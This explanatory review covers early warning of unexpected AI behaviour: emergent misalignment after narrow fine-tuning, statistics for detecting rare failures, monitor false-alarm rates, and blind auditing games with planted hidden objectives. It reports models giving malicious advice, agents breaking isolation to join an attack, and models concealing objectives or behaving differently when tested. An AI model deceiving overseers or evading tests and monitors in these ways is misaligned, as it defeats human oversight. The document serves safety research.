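# Early warning of unexpected AI behaviour: monitoring, red-teaming and stress-testing compared with incident response

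## What early warning means and why unexpected AI behaviour is hard to anticipate

In AI safety, early warning means getting a signal of unwanted behaviour in an AI system soon enough to act before the behaviour causes harm at scale. The behaviour is emergent, meaning that the developers neither intended nor foresaw it, and it appears with new training, larger scale, new tools or contact between several AI systems. Companies look for it by testing models before release, deliberately trying to make them misbehave, monitoring them in use and releasing them to a few people before many. Incident response starts later, once someone has found harm or a breach, and involves containing and investigating the problem, repairing the fault and reporting the incident.

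Lead time is the time between a usable signal and the harm it warns of. It has to be longer than the time people need to react. If a company needs a week to withdraw a model, a warning one day before the damage is of little use.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns its behaviour from enormous amounts of text and later rounds of training, rather than from rules its developers write. The developers find out what it does mostly by running it, so it can surprise them.

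### How unexpected behaviour arises

The best-documented source of unexpected behaviour is training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material. The second result suggests that flawed code was not enough by itself, and that the bad intent implied by the examples mattered.

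Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found it well outside programming. They generated wrong answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set, and asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. One model, trained on bad advice about cars and asked for ten ways to make money quickly, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training data. Rewarding a model for wrong answers, without showing it any, had a similar effect.

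Their explanation also shows why nobody predicted this behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits that activity into a very large number of separate features, many of which a person can label by looking at the text that triggers them. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. On this account, a model learns many characters from the text of its early training, and practice in giving bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, along with that character's other habits. A developer who looks at the fine-tuning data and sees insecure code has no obvious reason to expect the model to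 give advice on bank robbery.

How common the behaviour becomes depends heavily on the model, the data and the grading. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a prevalence (the share of responses or tasks in which the behaviour occurs) of between 27% and 35% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports material and then questioned on other subjects. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports much lower figures. After fine-tuning on data that expressed unusual aesthetic or scatological preferences, 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers met the criteria for misalignment. Screening those data for malice would not have given any warning, because they contained nothing malicious.

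Some evidence points the other way. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features back to web documents about villains and domination, then fine-tuned models on those documents. The human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment, but machine-written question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. Wang and colleagues likewise saw broad misalignment from human-written data only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. The effect is well established in the laboratory, but how often it occurs in ordinary product training is still unknown. It is not purely artificial, though. In the same work, Wang and colleagues found a behaviour nobody had planted, in which an internal version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, recommended suicide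 to users who had not raised the subject.

Longer tasks are a second source of unexpected behaviour. An AI agent, which works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, has more chances to do something unwanted than a chatbot that answers once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a limited group inside the company used a model trained for long-running work and saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. The company paused access, then restored it on a limited basis after building new tests and adding monitoring that covers whole sequences of actions. This is OpenAI's own account, but it also acknowledges a shortcoming in the company's testing.

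Agents can also behave in a group in ways that none of them would alone. According to the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages during a test of hacking skill in July 2026, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing one copy of a model at a time cannot show what many copies will do when they can communicate.

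### The 2023 proposal and the practices it arranged

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes proposed two kinds of test for finding dangerous properties in time. The first measures what a model could do, such as attack computer systems or manipulate people. The second measures what it is inclined to do, such as resist shutdown or pursue goals its developers never gave it. The researchers were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their simple rule was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned.

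The timing of the tests made this an early-warning scheme. Shevlane and colleagues spread them over a model's whole life and tied each result to a decision. Most current practices fit somewhere on their timeline.

Before training a model, developers can test smaller or earlier models and extrapolate the results to the planned one. They can then repeat the tests at intervals during training, and should delay or stop the run if the results are bad. Shevlane and colleagues themselves point out that a small model can be a poor guide to a larger one, because some abilities appear only at larger scale and performance on some tasks falls with scale before it rises.

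Next, staff start using the model in their own work, often before anyone outside the company has used it. At this stage the company can run a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that reads the system's activity and flags suspect cases. Shevlane and colleagues thought that even this internal use might need testing first, because a model that helps write a company's code could insert subtle vulnerabilities.

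Testing before release takes several forms. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system behave badly. A stress test puts it under unusual pressure, such as an impossible task, conflicting goals or a failing tool. In a deployment simulation, developers rerun past user conversations on the unreleased model to estimate how it will behave after release. Shevlane and colleagues wanted outside researchers and independent auditors to take part in pre-release testing, and suggested that regulators or industry standards set a minimum length for it.

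A staged release then gives the model to a small share of users and widens access only if no problem appears. Testing and monitoring continue after general release because, according to the 2023 plan, users find applications that nobody tried in the laboratory, and developers keep changing the model by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Incident response must also be ready at this point. People can also learn from a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

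Early tests expose almost nobody to a fault but resemble real use least, whereas observation after release is the most realistic but comes when a fault can already reach every user. Early tests may also be less useful because some models may recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues warned of one version of this, in which a model could deliberately show the desired behaviour during evaluation.

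The proposal was a plan, with little evidence yet that the tests would work. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a summary for a general audience, Shevlane (2023) acknowledged that the tests could miss some risks, for example because they depend on social or economic forces outside the model. The full paper also warned that a company might trust good test results too much and release a model it should have held back. It noted that many months passed after the release of the language model GPT-3 before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. If an ability can go unnoticed for that long in a widely studied model, a few weeks of testing will not find everything.

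### What a 2026 review still lists as unsolved

Three years later, many of the same gaps were still open. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature on managing the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and compared it with established safety standards from other industries. It lists specific problems, but it includes no experiments, so its findings are only as strong as the studies it cites.

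Unexpected AI behaviour is hard to anticipate partly because older methods assume that engineers can explain how a system works. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team takes each parameter of a process and asks what would happen if there were "no", "more" or "less" of it. This suits a chemical plant but is much harder to do for a general-purpose model, where nobody has a full list of parameters and the interactions are not linear. Records of past incidents are of limited help because most databases rely on voluntary reports, lean towards events that drew public attention, and cannot include events that have never happened.

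Ziosi and colleagues identify several weaknesses in current practice. Red-teaming regularly fails to find faults before release, and its quality depends on the skill of whoever does it. Most tests examine a single model, and methods for testing groups of interacting agents remain underdeveloped. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, but outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. Better detection would not solve two other problems: monitoring detects and escalates, but it reduces risk only when its signals trigger a timely intervention such as human review, restricted access or a return to an earlier version, and only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response or correction.

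### Known and unknown hazards

Most tests are designed to detect problems that people have already thought of. A team that worries about deception writes scenarios in which a model could deceive, and counts how often it does. Searching for unknown hazards is different because nobody can write the question in advance or say what a wrong answer looks like. Emergent behaviour is, by definition, unknown at first. Once someone has described it, teams can test for it, as OpenAI did after the failures of its long-running model.

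At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of correct and incorrect examples. Behavioural tests began to detect misalignment only when 25% of the health-advice examples or 75% of the code examples were incorrect. The activation of a "toxic persona" feature inside the model had already risen substantially at 5%, when those tests still read zero. The feature's activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test; other tests did find more deception in it. Based on these results, they suggested that such tools could become an "early warning system" for unexpected misalignment.

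But they had chosen that feature because they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for. To test how much this mattered, they put the test questions aside and ranked features only by how much each changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three related features still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million, so an analyst reading the list might well have noticed them. However, showing that a feature causes misbehaviour still required a known behaviour to measure, and Wang and colleagues did not know how that step would work without one. The setting also made the method easier to apply, because a short round of training on narrow data leaves a conspicuous trace, whereas ordinary training is longer and much more varied.

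Unknown hazards also make it hard to measure how well a test or monitor works. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many true cases there were. One way around this is the blind auditing game, an experiment in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team, not told what it is, tries to find it. However, a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself.

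### Three questions, and the evidence that bears on them

Any of these practices can be judged by whether it catches the behaviour, how much lead time it gives, and whether anyone acts on the signal. Judging detection means measuring both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that a test or monitor wrongly flags. A monitor that flags everything will catch the behaviour, but its users will soon stop reading the flags. Whether anyone acts depends more on the organisation than on the technology, and a practice that detects the behaviour early can still prevent nothing if nobody responds.

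No single kind of study answers all three, and the available evidence comes in seven kinds:

- Statistical theory sets limits on what a given number of tests can reveal about a rare behaviour.
- Blind experiments measure how often investigators find a fault that someone else has planted.
- Adversarial tests, which include red-teaming and stress tests, show what a model can do under pressure, though not how often it will do so in normal use.
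- Forecasts checked after release compare what developers predicted about a model with what it then did.
- Observation of running systems shows what monitors catch in real work, and at what cost in false alarms.
- Case reports trace what people knew before an incident and what they did about it, usually with no comparison group.
- Experience from medicine, nuclear power and banking covers decades of testing before use and surveillance afterwards, in systems that differ from AI in important ways.

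## The statistics of finding rare behaviour

A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 responses will usually get through 10,000 tests without a single failure. If it then produces ten million responses a day for the public, it will misbehave about 100 times a day. Even excellent tests give limited early warning when they cover far fewer responses than the model produces in deployment.

Call the prevalence of the behaviour p. Each response is then clean with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent of one another, all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

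1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 tests on average, a run of 10,000 tests has about a 10% chance of finding it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes 300,000 tests.

Developers usually have the reverse problem. They have run n tests without seeing the behaviour and want to know how common it could still be. The 95% upper bound on its prevalence, p, is the value at which there is a 5% chance that all n tests miss it, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If the behaviour were more common than that, it would show up in at least 95% of such sets of n tests. This result is called the rule of three.

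| Independent tests | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour | 95% upper bound if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,333 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 333,333 |

The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths, or even zero complications, from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out only a complication rate above 3%. Specialists in drug safety use the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups. In AI testing, if only 3,000 of 300,000 clean tests involved an agent using a command line, the bound for command-line work is 1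 in 1,000, even though the bound for all the tests together is 1 in 100,000.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. After 10,000 clean tests it allows up to 3,000 bad responses in ten million, but the true number may well be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a bound chosen out of caution can backfire when used in a later prediction or decision, and recommends using other knowledge about the risk. The tests also have to be independent. Asking 50 questions 200 times each produces 10,000 responses, which test those 50 questions thoroughly but provide little evidence about the rest of what users will ask.

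### Extrapolating from a small test set

Counting failures discards information, because two queries that both got a safe answer may have had very different chances of getting a bad one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal 999 times may get something else on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They used the differences between queries to forecast failures that had not yet happened.

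Most of the danger lies in the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain worse ones. The forecast extends the trend among the worst test queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of one particular bad answer directly.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). This keeps the queries in the same order but spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise bunch together near zero.
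3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the fraction of all queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach the higher scores.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds, by setting S = 1/n. This gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

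(The published paper has −b in step 5, which does not follow from its own previous line.)

The risk can grow quickly with the number of queries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fit gives a = −2 and b = −8.9. The worst query in 1,000 then has an elicitation probability of about 7%. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.5, Q is (11.5 − 8.9)/2 = 1.3, and the forecast probability for the worst query is about 76%. A developer might therefore see no failures when testing 1,000 queries, even though the deployment would contain a query that fails about three times in four.

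The straight line is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. In this theory, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends towards one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which log S is nearly straight at high scores. They gave an intuitive argument for this choice and otherwise relied on how well the forecasts worked.

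To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from as few as 100 queries and compared them with simulated deployments of up to 90,000. Across the settings for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. When 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they give false comfort, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

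The method can also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer in a deployment. That chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one, because the small probabilities add up over many queries.

Jones and colleagues found smaller errors on a less hostile task. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a legal or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error for the worst case was 0.06 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two options may be a poor guide to what an agent does when working on its own.

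All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption held in the experiments because the researchers drew both from one pool.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on prompts from real users labelled "toxic", forecasting the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

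They trace the errors to the assumptions that the scores keep following the straight line far beyond the test data and that the test set includes the kinds of query that will turn out worst. Even when both hold, a line fitted to only ten scores will vary from sample to sample.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. An early version of the training, without safeguards, also improved the forecast but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%, so a predictable model can still be dangerous. The largest model they trained was small by commercial standards.

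### Estimating the risk of a single query

Measuring elicitation probabilities directly takes many samples. If a query gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples have only a 5% chance of including one. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by computing the probability of one fixed sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same harmful information.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to count any harmful answer. They used importance sampling, an old technique for studying rare events. They drew answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and then corrected for the difference. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the real model is to produce it:

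estimated risk = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the real model ÷ probability under the less safe version]

If the real model is a thousand times less likely than the less safe version to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimate is right on average however the less safe version was made, provided that version can produce everything the real model can. But a poorly chosen version makes the estimate noisy, so Angell and colleagues searched for the one that kept the noise lowest.

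On standard tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest. That makes it relevant to unexpected behaviour as well as misuse, but only for behaviours already described to the judge, the AI model that grades the answers.

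Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording. They compared one answer per request, built by choosing the most likely word at each step, with 10,000 random samples.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
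| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that tied on a single try were ten points apart after repeated tries. Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer over 10,000 tries, even with a model that never gave one. The figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was much more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, but the figures in the right-hand column are still approximate.

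Angell and colleagues then tested whether the risks measured on some queries predict the risks of others. They took 309 of the requests, had another model reword each one 25 times, and randomly split the resulting 7,725 queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% to represent deployment. Rewording alone could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so the risk of one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another. Across the whole collection, however, the evaluation set predicted well how likely the worst deployment query was to exceed a given level of risk.

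This was a fairly easy test. The random split put rewordings of almost every request in both sets, so the deployment set held hardly any new subjects. It was also only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set. The prediction used the observed spread of risks without a fitted line, so it cannot account for a query worse than any in the evaluation set. To cover such queries, a developer would have to put Angell and colleagues' estimates into Jones and colleagues' extrapolation, which assumes that the mix of queries does not change. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have, and so far it covers only single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

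### Why most alarms are false

Once a model is in use, data is no longer scarce, but a different problem arises. Suppose a monitor reads ten million turns of conversation, of which 100 are bad, the same prevalence of 1 in 100,000. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

Suppose a monitor checks 10 million turns, of which 100 are bad, and catches 90 of the bad ones. If it also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless turns, that adds about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,090 alarms are then real, and reading them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

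The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

(prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate]

This monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 110,000 for half its alarms to be real. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since even 100% would add only ten true alarms. Filtering web text for rare languages poses the same problem. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives the example of a filter that wrongly accepts 0.01% of 100 billion documents, returning 10 million mistakes alongside about 10,000 genuine documents.

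It also matters whether the false-alarm rate is per sequence or per step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. On long tasks, a rate of 0.1% per step is much worse than 0.1% per sequence. If errors were independent, the per-step rate would produce at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless 200-step tasks.

How much this matters depends on what the alarms are for. Someone has to deal with all 10,090 alarms to stop every bad turn, but one recognised case may be enough to show that a new behaviour exists. A reviewer who reads about 340 alarms picked at random has a 95% chance of seeing a real one, and would have to read 300,000 unfiltered turns for the same chance. A monitor whose alarms are 99% false can therefore still give early warning of a recurring behaviour, provided that the reviewer recognises it after hundreds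 of false alarms. It is much less useful against a single act that does all its damage at once.

A second stage of review sharply raises the share of alarms that are real. Suppose another checker reads only the flagged turns, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. It keeps 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 100 of the 10,000 false ones, so 45% of the alarms that reach a person are now real. *Agentic Security* (2026) states that when two stages make independent errors, their sensitivities multiply and so do their false-alarm rates. The second stage therefore also lowers overall sensitivity, here from 90% to 81%.

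Independence is hard to achieve because two checkers built on the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs. *Agentic Security* argues that two prompts to one model amount to a single detector with extra delay. In the example above, if the second checker shared enough of the first one's mistakes that it confirmed half of the false alarms, 5,000 would remain, and fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms would be real. Using a model from a different provider makes the second checker more independent, as does using a different kind of evidence.

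*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports counts for a layered system of this kind in computer security. In a two-day run, 422,509 events a day produced 4,732 signals, which the system combined into 85 alerts for a language model to judge. Between 42 and 47 alerts a day reached human analysts, and two or three of those were false. The language model cost a thousand to ten thousand times more per decision than the earlier stages, so it came last. The counts come from security logs rather than conversations with an AI model, and they do not show how many attacks the early stages dropped.

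Later stages cannot recover what the first stage missed. In the ten-million-turn example, ten bad turns remain among the nearly ten million that the monitor did not flag, a prevalence of about one in a million. By the rule of three, someone would have to check about three million randomly chosen unflagged turns to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A company can measure the monitor's false-alarm rate in an afternoon by reading alarms, but it largely has to guess how sensitive the monitor is to rare behaviour in real traffic.

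### Where the formulas stop working

The calculations so far assume that the grader recognises every bad response. If the grader catches only a fraction s of them, the chance of finding a behaviour of frequency p in n tests falls to 1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ. With a grader that catches half, 300,000 tests are equivalent to 150,000 with a perfect grader, and the chance of finding a 1-in-100,000 behaviour drops from 95% to 78%.

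If nobody has thought to look for a behaviour, s is zero, and running more tests won't raise the chance of finding it above zero. For example, when the models that learned to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice, a grader that checked only for flaws in code would have missed the advice. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. Developers who keep their test transcripts can at least grade them again once they know what to look for.

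The calculation also fails when inputs change after release. A run of 300,000 tests with no misbehaviour gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on its prevalence, but only for the kind of use that was tested. If 1% of real use is new, perhaps because of a new tool, and the model misbehaves in 1 in 100 of those responses, the overall prevalence is 1 in 10,000, ten times the upper bound.

Forecasts extrapolated from tests also become less accurate when the test prompts differ from those in deployment. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew test prompts only from the mildest family in their password game and deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures, yet their extremes can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. Testing on recent real traffic,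 as in a deployment simulation, reduces the difference between test and deployment inputs. Jones and colleagues suggest small trial releases and forecasts that developers update during use. However, past traffic cannot represent how people trying to misuse a model will change their queries in response to it.

The argument is weakest when a model behaves differently under test, because the tests then sample the wrong behaviour. If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, only 30,000 of 300,000 tests are useful, and the chance of catching a 1-in-100,000 behaviour falls from 95% to 26%. Even 26% is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests the model fails to recognise are a random sample. If the situations that would trigger the behaviour are also the ones that look most like tests, the unrecognised 10% may include none of them. Extrapolation does not solve the problem,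 because a model that suppresses the behaviour under test also lowers the elicitation probabilities on which the forecast is based.

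## Blind experiments with deliberately planted behaviours

In a blind auditing game, the team that planted the behaviour knows what it is, so investigators who find nothing have certainly missed something. Over many planted behaviours, the share they find measures the sensitivity of their methods. If the game includes harmless models, it can also measure false alarms.

In the simplest version, the right answer is a single word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that gives hints about a keyword but never says it, so researchers can check whether a method for drawing out the secret has worked. But the hints sometimes give the word away, in which case a correct guess doesn't prove that the method uncovered anything hidden.

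Most games have involved only a handful of models or teams, so their results are imprecise. A method that catches 37% of planted behaviours will catch three out of three about one time in 20, so a perfect score on three rules out only detection rates below about 37%.

### Finding a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated one model. The planted objective involved the reward model, a second AI model that companies use during training to score a chatbot's answers in imitation of human judges. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

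The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's own models, on documents that presented all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They held back the other five as a check, and the model exploited those too. Nothing connected the 52 behaviours except the claim that reward models scored them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. At first the model readily disclosed this objective when asked, so they trained it not to.

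The four teams received this model knowing only that something was wrong with it. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic gave each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to find the cause and list other bad behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors. The game tested diagnosis more than detection, and it could not measure false alarms because it included no harmless model.

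Three of the four teams succeeded. All three had a representative sample of the model's training data, and the team that failed did not. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the very small part of that data that described the reward models' errors. After that, a team could read the full list of errors or ask the model for all the information it could give on the subject.

The teams reached that point in several ways:

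- They chatted with the model and catalogued its odd answers, of which there were many.
- They asked it to rate its own character. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
- They wrote the opening words of an answer and let the model continue. Sometimes it went on to write that it was taking care not to mention reward models.
- They used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious concepts in its internal activity.

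The fastest team used sparse autoencoders. One researcher gave the model text about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, searched the features that became active, and found the crucial training data within 90 minutes. Anthropic then used the same text in an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, which found the documents equally well. Both methods probably succeeded because the search text resembled the documents, so the sparse autoencoder may not have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding.

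The sparse autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a symptom, in this case a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the training data for chocolate omelettes returned more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about errors in reward models, and switching them on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. The method is useful for an investigator who has noticed odd behaviour and wants to know its cause.

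Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, since this was one experiment with four of them. It also pointed out that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault. That matters a great deal for emergent behaviour, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o giving malicious advice after being fine-tuned on insecure code. Its fine-tuning data contained no document about malicious advice for an auditor to find.

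### Replacing the human investigators

Skilled human auditors are scarce, and each can play a game only once because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic replaced human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh as many times as needed, and tested three agents on different tasks.

One agent played the same game as the four human teams, using chat, analysis of the training data and tools for examining the model's internals. A single run solved it 13% of the time. Its main weakness was sticking with an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%, about the same as the 43% expected from four independent runs with a perfect judge to pick out any correct answer. Extra runs help less than independent runs with a perfect judge would when the agents repeat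 one another's mistakes or a correct answer gets lost among wrong ones.

A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had described to it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent, which was given no description, held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Looking for an unspecified behaviour is closer to early warning of emergent behaviour than writing a test for a known one.

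The 13% and 42% figures may somewhat overstate how well the agent performs, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop it, although the company took steps to avoid tailoring the agent to that one case. The agents also failed in ways people would not, such as losing track during a long investigation, so their results are an imperfect guide to which tools would help a human auditor.

### AuditBench and the gap between evidence and answers

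Testing a method on a single planted objective cannot show whether it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 different behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

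The researchers started from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B and planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Each version then received either milder or stronger training against confessing, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Before this training, the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations in about 9%. After the stronger training, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

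An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was correct. This is a generous standard, because in a real audit nobody would say which of the ten guesses was right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench does not measure false alarms.

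The 13 sets of tools were ordinary chat alone and chat with one of 12 additions:

- Four additions worked through the model's outputs. The agent could write the start of an answer, have the model write the user's side of a conversation, have it continue plain text, or read results from Petri, an automated testing program.
- Three more put a helper model in charge of the first three techniques. It wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results to the agent.
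- Five used the model's internals. These were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which shows the words a model is leaning towards partway through its calculation), activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words), and two kinds of steering, which alters the internal activity to push the model towards honesty or confession.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
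|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of the three output techniques, used by the agent itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Answer openings, prompts written by a helper | 51.6% |
| User's side of the conversation, prompts written by a helper | 53.2% |
| Plain-text continuation, prompts written by a helper | 58.0% |

The same three techniques made no difference when the agent used them itself, but raised the success rate by 16 to 22 percentage points when a helper supplied the prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues call the wider problem a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence and still not help the agent reach the answer.

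The agents often did not use the tools. In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. When an agent could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would have produced anyway.

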